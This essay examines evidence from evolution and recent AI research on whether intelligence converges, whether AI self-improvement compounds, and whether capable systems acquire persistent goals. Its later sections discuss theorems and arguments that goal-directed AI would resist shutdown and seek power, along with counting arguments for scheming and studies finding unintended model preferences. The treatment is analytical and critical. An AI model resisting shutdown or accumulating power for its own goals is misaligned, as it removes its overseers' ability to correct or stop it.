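Evolution in separate branches of the animal kingdom is the closest thing we have to repeated runs of the same search. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, hide food and deceive thieves. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to recognise themselves in mirrors.

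All this is convergence in behaviour, and the brains behind it could work quite differently. There is now some evidence about mechanism in birds and mammals. In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues published a comparison in *Science* of the developing pallium in chicks, geckos and mice. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and includes the mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals have circuits there that process sights and sounds in similar ways. But the matching neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo, and the excitatory ones follow different genetic programmes from early on. The researchers concluded that the similar circuits probably evolved separately.

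That comes closer to supporting the attractor argument, though it concerns the senses and not planning or reasoning. The two lineages also started with many of the same parts. A companion study of chickens, led by Bastienne Zaremba, found that the inhibitory neurons of the pallium are much the same in birds and mammals, presumably because both inherited them.

Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem about eyes. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the genes that control their growth are older than any eye. The wormlike ancestor might likewise have had some obscure feature that was very unlikely to evolve but made clever descendants possible. It already had neurons, which as far as anyone knows evolved only once. So this evidence suggests only that it was fairly easy for evolution to get from early nervous systems to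 crows and octopuses.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites the biologist Ernst Mayr's argument that only one of some 50 billion species has evolved human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence that such intelligence is unlikely to evolve than the number suggests, because species are not independent trials. Most are close relatives of other species, and very few had brains from which a few changes could have led to ours.

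Carl Shulman has set out three ways to explain why many animals are clever but only one species has developed technology. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a crow's or an octopus's. It may require one more very improbable step. Or the common ancestor of these animals may have happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend. If the first explanation is right, there must be some reason why no other species developed technology. A plausible one is that humans took over the niche of dominant tool-user and outlived every other hominid, possibly driving some of them to extinction. The first species to reach that point on any planet would probably be the only one there at that level. But birds and mammals with large brains lived for tens of millions of years before any of them built a fire, so the step from large brains to technology can't have been very easy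 either.

### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if someone rewound the tape of life and let it run again, there would be almost no chance of anything like human intelligence reappearing. Simon Conway Morris, who had worked on the fossils at the centre of Gould's book, replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution keeps arriving at the same few solutions, and that something like a human being was close to inevitable.

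Bacteria reproduce quickly enough for researchers to run evolution several times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with the history of animals. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed them all the same small amount of glucose. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. All twelve populations came to grow faster on glucose, and their cells became larger. Only one evolved the ability to eat citrate, after about 31,000 generations.

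Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples as the experiment ran, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart that population from different points in its history. In 2008 they reported that no citrate-eaters appeared among more than 8 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them more readily. Some earlier mutation had apparently made citrate use more likely to evolve, and the other eleven populations had not acquired that mutation or anything equivalent.

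This seems to support Gould, but the rare outcome became common when survival depended on it. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food and obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants. The first steps took as few as 12 generations. The size of the basin therefore depended on what the search rewarded.

The comparison with intelligence is loose, because the bacteria only had to switch on a transporter gene that they already had. But it suggests one reason human-level intelligence could be rare in nature and easier to reach on purpose. Natural selection favors intelligence only weakly, because brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten within a year gains little from learning. AI developers select for capability directly and supply the energy it requires.

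### Planets where it worked

A more basic objection is that people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two extremes. In one, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, evolution can reach them through small improvements, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable algorithms are so rare that intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, everyone who considers the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't infer from our own existence how easily intelligence evolves, just as we can't estimate the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners.

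In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a stronger conclusion, that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than its star lasts. On Earth it took about half the Sun's lifetime. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the life of a star, so Carter thought it unlikely that the two timescales just happened to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took far longer, most planets would run out of time, and the rare successes would tend to come late.

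Carter's model has a few "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) describes as "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose that intelligence requires three steps in a fixed order, and that each takes on average ten times as long as the planet stays habitable. If the steps could happen in any order, each would have about a 0.1 chance of happening in that time, and all three would have a chance of about 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Only one of the six possible orders is right, so the chance that intelligence evolves in time is about 1 in 6,000.

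On the planets that succeed, the three events are about equally likely to have fallen anywhere in the window, like three darts thrown at a line. On average they divide it into four equal parts. This remains true if the steps are much harder, or if some are harder than others:

| Average time for each step, in habitable windows | Chance that all three happen | Average timing where they do |
|---|---|---|
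| 10, 10, 10 | 1 in 6,000 | 25%, 50% and 75% of the window |
| 100, 100, 100 | 1 in 6 million | 25%, 50% and 75% of the window |
| 10, 100, 1,000 | 1 in 6 million | 25%, 50% and 75% of the window |

The early appearance of life on Earth doesn't prove that life starts easily. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) illustrates why with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Without a time limit, the three hardest locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, they took about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, so someone who heard only about successes couldn't tell these locks apart by their times.

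The gap between the last step and the end of the window has the same average length as the other gaps, so with *n* hard steps the time left should be about the length of the window divided by *n* + 1. Carter first assumed a window of 10 billion years with 5 billion left, which gives one step. Later climate models reduced the time left to about 1 billion years out of 5.6 billion, which gives between four and five steps.

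In theory, the steps are evenly spaced only on average. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates as the origins of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Five points placed at random in a window of time would usually be much less regular. They divide the window into six gaps, and on average the longest takes up 41% of it and the shortest 3%. The record is cited as support for the theory but is more regular than the theory predicts, perhaps because later writers made even spacing one of the tests for choosing the steps.

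The model is more useful for ruling things out. If seven hard steps were necessary, about 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, fewer than 1 in a billion would. So luck could account for a few enormously improbable steps, but not for hundreds of them throughout evolution. Probably at most one hard step came after our line split from the chimpanzees' some 6 million years ago. If one of five hard steps came at the very end, the chance that another fell within the same 6 million years is about 0.5%.

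### Bad odds or late oxygen

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. Before looking at the record, they assumed that the average time for a step could be anything from a few minutes to 10¹⁰ billion years, a range of 24 factors of ten, each equally likely. If a step took a billion years, an average below 100 million years is very unlikely, which removes the fastest 13. Of the 11 that remain, fewer than two are shorter than the time for which Earth stays habitable. The fossil record can rule out fast steps, but it can't distinguish a slow step from an extremely slow one, because people would see the same history either way.

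The four steps were the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. The initial estimate was an 18% probability that these steps occur fast enough to give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of intelligent life. Including their dates reduced that probability to 0.03%.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. In a version with three steps, they would have had to rule out any average time above about 40 billion years to leave even a 10% probability that the odds of success were better than 1 in 10. They consider such a limit unrealistic, but so little is known about how these steps happened that a limit of 10¹⁰ billion years is also a guess. A second, unrelated origin of life would be much better evidence than any choice of range, because it would show that the step isn't astronomically rare.

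Mills and colleagues challenge the whole framework. Something that happened once need not have been unlikely. The first organisms to manage it may have taken over the niche and kept others out, or changed the environment so that it could not happen again. It may also have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. For example, biologists long thought that a complex cell had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part of itself only once, over a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three known photosynthetic species descend from this second event, compared with more than half a million from the first. If that small group had died out long ago, nobody would know that the second event had happened.

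The delay could also have an ordinary cause, such as a lack of oxygen. Carter had asked what could have delayed intelligence, and geologists have several answers, including this one. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53–59% as much oxygen as today's. According to Mills and colleagues, the atmosphere did not reliably have that much until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Before then, people could not have evolved, however good evolution was at producing brains.

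This weakens the argument for extreme rarity but doesn't establish the opposite, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard steps. Rising oxygen may itself have required luck, and it leaves the last 400 million years unexplained. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a version in which intelligence required land vertebrates, which in turn had to wait for oxygen. This made fast rates much more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability remained on odds worse than 1 in a trillion. Even a burst of recent steps would not settle whether those steps were improbable. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) shows that improbable steps will cluster toward the present if disasters can undo steps and complex life is more vulnerable to disasters.

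Astronomers may be able to test the two accounts by looking for oxygen-rich air on older planets that resemble Earth. Such air should be common if there are no hard steps, and very rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a fluke.

### How to count observers

How much anyone can learn from our own existence is also a philosophical question. Suppose that intelligence evolves either on 1 in 100 suitable planets or on 1 in 100 billion, and that both seem equally likely beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles:

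- Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of all the observers there are. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever theory is true, so the odds stay even.
- The self-indication assumption adds that our existence favours theories with more observers. The first theory implies a billion times as many, so the odds become a billion to one in its favour.

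The second principle is almost enough by itself to save the inference from evolution, and it would also overturn the result of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. But its implications are uncomfortably strong, because anyone who gives even the slightest initial probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. The principle also doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because most civilisations would then have appeared earlier in their planets' histories than we did.

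Under self-sampling, the useful evidence comes from outside our own ancestry. We could not exist unless our ancestors had evolved every ability that people need, but we could exist without clever octopuses. If one theory implies that animals like octopuses appear on every planet with people, and another implies that they appear on 1% of such planets, their existence on Earth favours the first theory by 100 to 1.

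This dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because much of the possible luck lies in steps that engineers can skip. A company doesn't have to originate life, evolve a cell with a nucleus or wait for oxygen. Luck matters only if it was necessary for something the company has to reproduce. The clever animals make that unlikely for the steps between the first nervous systems and crows. Luck could still have been necessary for the neuron itself, since simple models of neurons may leave out something important, or for the last step to human beings. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an example of how that last step could have depended on luck. Some linguists think that grammar depends on one new operation, which combines two items into a set and can then combine that set with something else. If this operation had required 30 independent genetic variants, each with even odds of being present,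 and had given no advantage until all were present, the probability of getting them together by chance would be about 1 in a billion. Other linguists think that language evolved gradually, as the eye did, because each improvement was useful.

### The human jump

Soares points out that humans, using machines, outdo all other animals on old measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo carried, even though our ancestors were never selected for skill at rocketry. He takes this as a sign that natural selection had happened to reach the attractor, a general way of thinking that also worked on problems very different from those on the savanna.

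Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, explains the jump without an attractor. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection makes one. For most of history, parents passed on almost nothing but their genome, so nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture changed this. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, and each update is worth about as much as one round of selection, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the jump came when people began to pass on what they had learned.

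The dates fit Pope's account quite well, since most of the visible change came after the brain had evolved. *Homo sapiens* appeared at least 200,000 years ago, the earliest known artwork dates from around 80,000 years ago, and farming began about 12,000 years ago.

But by his own figures, culture should overtake the genome as soon as animals pass on more than about a billionth of what they learn. Chimpanzees surely pass on more than that, since their young learn to crack nuts by watching their elders. Yet chimpanzee technology has hardly improved, so being able to pass knowledge on can't be sufficient.

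Steven Byrnes argues in his review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the better ones, and keep building on those. He thinks Pope explains the first of these and neglects the other two. If a group of mathematicians spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data from outside, because they can tell which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. Byrnes thinks this judgement drives and directs science, with experiments as its input.

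So culture explains why the jump was so fast, and judgement may explain why only one species made it. This preserves part of Soares's reading. Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas is a general strategy that works in both 17th-century physics and modern biotechnology. This strategy also seems to have a wide basin once people exist. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia lived apart for more than 10,000 years, and both developed farming, cities and writing. However, these largely separate cultural searches both started with human brains, so they aren't evidence of how easily a search reaches such brains.

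Pope and Byrnes disagree about whether AI has such a jump ahead of it. Pope thinks developers have already made it, since they put their computing power into training one large model instead of splitting it among millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. He thinks progress could still be rapid if AI systems speed up AI research or collect their own data, but he expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans. Byrnes thinks the models available when he wrote largely lacked the second and third ingredients, because they couldn't permanently discard a mistaken belief and build on the correction. He expects a transition, probably over more than one training run, when AI systems can do this in every field. GPT-6 Astra has since done something like it on a small scale by working out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games and keeping notes on them, though the notes stay outside its weights.

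### What carries over to AI training

Pope and Byrnes agree that evolution is a poor model of AI training. The two searches differ in nearly everything that would let someone predict one from the other, and what a person learns in a lifetime resembles training more closely:

| | Natural selection | Learning in a lifetime | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it selects on | Surviving offspring | Rewards and errors of prediction | Error or reward on training tasks |
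| Where it stores the result | A genome of about 750 megabytes | The connections of one brain | The weights of a network |
| What it passes on | The genome, with some changes | Whatever others pick up by watching, listening or reading | Exact copies of the weights |

Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the code that trains a network, and a lifetime's learning to the training run. Evolution corresponds to the researchers' search for better code. On this comparison, evolution is mainly evidence about how hard it is to find a good learning algorithm. It is much weaker evidence about what gradient descent will do with the algorithms that companies already have.

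Despite all these differences, the human brain shows that a general learner can exist, run on the materials and energy of a human head, and acquire its skills from about twenty years of experience. Selection effects can't undermine this conclusion, because it holds no matter how lucky evolution was.

Evolution also got from worms to scientists through a series of small changes, each good enough to survive. A general strategy is therefore unlike the setting of a combination lock, because approximations to it are useful. But evolution made these changes to genomes, where changing one gene can alter the growth of a whole brain. A small change to a network's weights does nothing comparable, so gradient descent may have no similar path from a given starting point. Researchers who rewrite the training code are better placed to find one. They can also abandon a bad design, whereas in evolution an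 early type of nervous system that filled every niche might have permanently prevented a better one from evolving.

Clever animals have evolved repeatedly, which suggests that researchers who have something equivalent to neurons won't need extraordinary luck to match a crow's intelligence. That helps them reach human level only if a crow's way of thinking can be scaled up. It may not scale, just as the methods that made chess programs superhuman in the 1990s led to almost no progress on other problems.

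The amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much engineers would need. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest computer of 2012 managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Evolution's success is therefore compatible with almost any forecast of when people will match it.

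The speed of the human jump is the least safe feature to project onto AI. It arose because brains learned about a billion times as often as genomes changed, and no developer would set up training so wastefully. A smaller version of this gap exists in current AI systems. Much of what a model works out in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If developers could reliably feed the useful part back into the weights, every copy would have it at once. The gain would be far less than a billionfold, because companies probably use about as much computing power to run their models as to train them, but the mechanism would be the one Pope describes.

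## Whether the pull continues past human level and brings goals with it

An attractor for general strategies would not guarantee that a search goes from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, or that the systems it finds pursue goals persistently. Evolution has produced nothing smarter than people, so its record can't show whether a search that reaches human level will go further. The risk argument also depends on capable systems having persistent goals, because a system that only answers questions accurately has little reason to resist its developers.

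### One architecture for all

Yampolskiy conjectures that self-improving systems converge on one architecture. If he is right, the pull would continue past human level to the maximum possible intelligence. He reasons that if intelligence has an upper limit, such systems will eventually reach it, probably by different routes. They will then shorten their source code to run faster, until each has found the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects this program to be a practical variant of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Two such systems on opposite sides of the universe could cooperate without communicating, since each could predict the other by simulating itself.

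Yampolskiy's step from speed to short code is doubtful, even apart from the exceptions he allows (no upper limit, several equally short programs at the maximum, or systems specialised for different environments). A table of products takes far more space than the rules of long multiplication, but looking up an answer is quicker than working it out. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, has very short code but is hopelessly slow. A system may therefore lengthen its code to run faster, and the best way to do that depends on its hardware and the problems it usually meets. The behaviour of self-improving systems might still converge, but Yampolskiy's argument gives little reason to expect their mechanisms to.

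He also reviews reasons to doubt that self-improvement can go far. One, from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, is that a million rounds of self-improvement add at most about 20 bits of information. Anyone who has the first program can reproduce its millionth successor by running the process a million times, and the number one million takes only about 20 bits to write down. But a program can gain a lot of skill without gaining much information. For example, self-play can turn the rules of Go, which fit on a page, into superhuman play. The limit also doesn't apply to a system that reads or runs experiments, because it takes in new information from outside.

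Yampolskiy sketches a second objection, that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent. Ordinary programming is a counterexample, since people have written chess programs that easily beat their programmers.

A more practical difficulty is that a system has to recognise its own improvements. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, the system needs a way to choose between them. Nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above the tester's own, and errors too small for the tests to detect could build up over many generations.

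### When improvement compounds and when it stalls

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this as a question about returns, namely how much further improvement each improvement brings when a system uses its intelligence to improve itself.

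He illustrates the question with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. The team reached a k of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

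For AI, k can stand for the number of points of capability that each new point brings in the next generation. Suppose that people make a first improvement of 10 points and then leave the system to itself:

| Generation | Gain if k = 0.9 | Total | Gain if k = 1.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 27.1 | 12.1 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 65.1 | 23.6 | 159.4 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 98.5 | 983.5 |

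The total never passes 100 if k is 0.9, but it grows without limit if k is 1.1. After three generations, the two totals are still close enough that an observer could easily confuse them.

Returns can also shrink much faster. In many search problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing work as the one before, so performance grows only with the logarithm of the work. If gains follow log₂, a system that does 1,000 units of work gains 9.966 points. Adding those points to the original 1,000 units raises the gain to 9.980, and repeating this with the new gain doesn't change the third decimal place. Yudkowsky calls this a fizzle. If returns shrank this fast, millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve only slightly more than one.

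Yudkowsky calls the case where k is slightly above 1 a combustion, in which AI would speed up economic growth over months or years with no single system far ahead. He takes this to be roughly Hanson's view. In an explosion, k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, because a system can rewrite its software or obtain more computers without waiting for a new chip factory. His evidence for large returns is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified. It is also evidence about how evolution improved brains, and engineers working on software may get different returns.

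Superintelligence doesn't require an explosion. If it lies 50 points above the starting level, the system with k at 0.9 reaches it in the seventh generation and stalls afterwards. Conversely, a system with k at 1.1 that starts far below human level may run out of possible improvements before it becomes intelligent.

### Claude's share of the work

The most detailed public figures on AI's part in building AI come from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by the company's own count, its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The count uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy and means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked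 fully autonomously. It based the count on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them.

Claude's 26% share of the work does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. It could be smaller if people spend much of the time they save on checking.

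Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. An outside estimate from November 2026 comes close to one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If this means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than a doubling.

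METR made its estimate independently, but it used data from Anthropic's own benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may therefore exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that the details would show others how to go faster. Some employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason to treat self-reported gains with caution.

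### A loop that doesn't yet sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their answer comes from following one improvement around the loop:

1. Researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, so a given result takes half as much computing power. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, this adds about 4.5 points.
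2. Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage.
3. Ideas get harder to find. Judging by past growth rates, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or the pace of progress falls.

The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 points are enough to double research productivity, which takes a little over 15% per point.

Nobody has measured the productivity gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point had added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

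The 9% depends entirely on self-reports, and they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a review, METR (2026) had already judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how the company framed the questions.

In their model, a gain of 9% per point means that raising efficiency by 1% raises research effort by about 0.56%. If it kept that strength, even a loop this weak would eventually make progress 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as people and computing power would by themselves, and the acceleration would then stop. METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore not evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

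But the average may hide a recent change. If the first 8 of the 16 points brought no gain in productivity, the last 8 brought about 19% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that AI systems do not yet design their own successors without people, and that their doing so is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

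A loop that sustains itself could still improve only part of what a superintelligence needs. Suppose a training run uses one unit of computing power on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one 100 times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.01, so the whole run becomes less than twice as efficient. Progress then depends on the process that AI can't help with. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as tuning algorithms against a benchmark, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough to keep the loop going, because researchers can quickly check whether an algorithm has become faster. Meanwhile, AI might hardly improve at running a hospital. Hanson would expect something like this, while believers in a simple core would expect the narrow gains to spread.

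### How long compounding could last

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and asks how long a system stays above it. His version of k is

χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this benefit that remains after testing, review and other bottlenecks, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the ratio.

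In an illustrative example, Burtsev puts today's AI at 0, broad human-level competence at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the current research approach at 1, and he sets σ to 2 ÷ (1 − x) at capability x. If χ × a stays at 5, its ratio to σ is 2.5 today, 1.25 at human level and 0.5 at superintelligence. Improvement stops compounding at 0.6, a little past human level. The system could still reach superintelligence, but only if people kept investing or somebody found a new approach that moved the limit.

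The positions on this scale are arbitrary, so we can't use the example to predict where compounding will end. It does show that feedback can be strong at human level and weak above it. The attractor argument holds only if opportunities for improvement last, and a simple core of intelligence could even make that less likely, because a system may soon have little left to improve in a short core.

Burtsev also shows that companies can pass the threshold together even if none has passed it alone. If each of two companies gets back 0.7 points from every point of its own and 0.4 from every point of its rival's, the combined figure is 1.1. Limiting self-improvement inside each company would then not be enough, because published papers and departing employees would still carry gains from one company to the other.

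The time needed to develop a new model limits how fast capabilities can improve. However fast research goes, the effect of a small gain can multiply by at most the ratio in each development cycle. With a ratio of 1.25 and a six-month cycle, that is 25% growth every six months. An explosion over a few days would need a much higher ratio or a cycle that lasts hours. A system might have a cycle that short if it can update its own weights while it works, but not if it has to wait for a new training run.

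### Ngo's question

A system could go through all this and still not have goals in the sense that worries Soares, who treats the goal as the attractor's free parameter. Richard Ngo, an AI-safety researcher, answered Soares's post with the comparison between mass and energy. He asked for the strongest reason to think that systems won't come close to mastering accurate thinking before they learn to pursue goals coherently. His comparison shows how much quantities can matter. If people could turn all the electricity they generate in a year into matter, they would get little more than a tonne.

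Ngo suspected Yudkowsky would answer that both abilities are basically the same structure. The best support for this is Yudkowsky and Soares's point that research involves steering. But a research project requires a system to stay on course only until the project ends, and somebody else can choose the goal. Resisting shutdown requires a goal that outlasts the task, and Drexler's services rely on this difference. A car's navigation system recalculates the route each time the driver misses a turn, but does nothing to stop the driver from switching it off.

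A system's design may also affect whether it keeps its intended values in new situations. Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that natural selection acts directly on behaviour, whereas some AI systems learn a model of the world, a way of scoring outcomes and a plan as separate parts, and can test the plan in the model before acting. The commenter expected this to help, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

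Commercial pressure is a simpler reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals persistently. Customers want software that can finish a job that takes several days without supervision, so companies train systems to keep going when they hit obstacles. This would produce goal-directed systems even if accuracy and goal pursuit were unrelated. This argument doesn't establish whether the persistence would stay within the assigned task.

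### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect goal-directed systems to resist shutdown. It considers agents that move between a finite number of states, receive a reward that depends on the state, and always follow the best possible policy.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Each of the four final states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to distribute these rewards, and the shutdown state gets the highest one in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on. If staying on gave the agent 999 final states to choose from, shutdown would be best for 1 distribution in 1,000.

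The theorem extends this kind of counting to more complicated environments. Roughly, if one action gives an agent options that match all those another action offers, plus some extra ones, then for most ways of shuffling the rewards, the best policy will not favour the more limited action. The result applies most clearly to agents that care about the distant future about as much as the present. The agent doesn't need to enjoy power or fear death, because options are useful for most goals.

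But the theorem gives every shuffle equal weight, and developers don't choose rewards at random. If they reward a system for accepting shutdown, they are deliberately picking one of the 6 distributions. Belrose and Pope found the same problem in counting arguments for scheming. The theorem shows how common a tendency is among possible goals, but training could favour the exceptions.

A trained network is also not an optimal policy. Training strengthens whatever patterns of behaviour earned reward on the training tasks, and the network need not try to maximise reward anywhere else. Turner later argued that reward should be seen as something that shapes a system, not as the system's goal. In 2022, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem to many decision procedures that aren't optimal, provided that changing their settings can redirect them toward a wide range of outcomes. This brings the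 theorem closer to real systems, but it is still a claim about most settings, not about the particular ones that training selects. The theorem becomes more relevant the more a system plans toward distant outcomes, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a system.

### Consistent answers and erratic work

Experiments can test whether language models are becoming more coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can describe them. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. They found that as models became more capable, cycles became rarer and a single utility function predicted the choices better. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted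 average value of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires.

The preferences of different models grew more alike too. This counts against the claim that capability leaves goals completely unconstrained, though shared training text is a likely cause of the similarity. The similarity gives developers little reassurance, because the shared preferences included some that nobody intended, such as valuing people's lives differently according to their nationality.

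These results concern what a model chooses when it is required to answer a short question. Better prediction of text might make a model's answers more consistent without making the model pursue anything, just as a novelist can answer consistently for a character without acting on the answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more often acted on their stated preferences in open-ended questions, but these tests were also brief.

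In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied longer tasks. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal should err consistently, so most of its error should be bias. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

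The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but often no more coherent, or even less so, on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, incoherence in this sense can rise even as bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model's error consists of 8 units of bias and 2 of variance, and a large model's error consists of 1 unit of each. The large model's incoherence is 50%, compared with the small model's 20%, but it has half the variance and its total error is 2 units instead of 10. Incoherence measures variance's share of the error, so a higher value doesn't show that larger models are less consistent.

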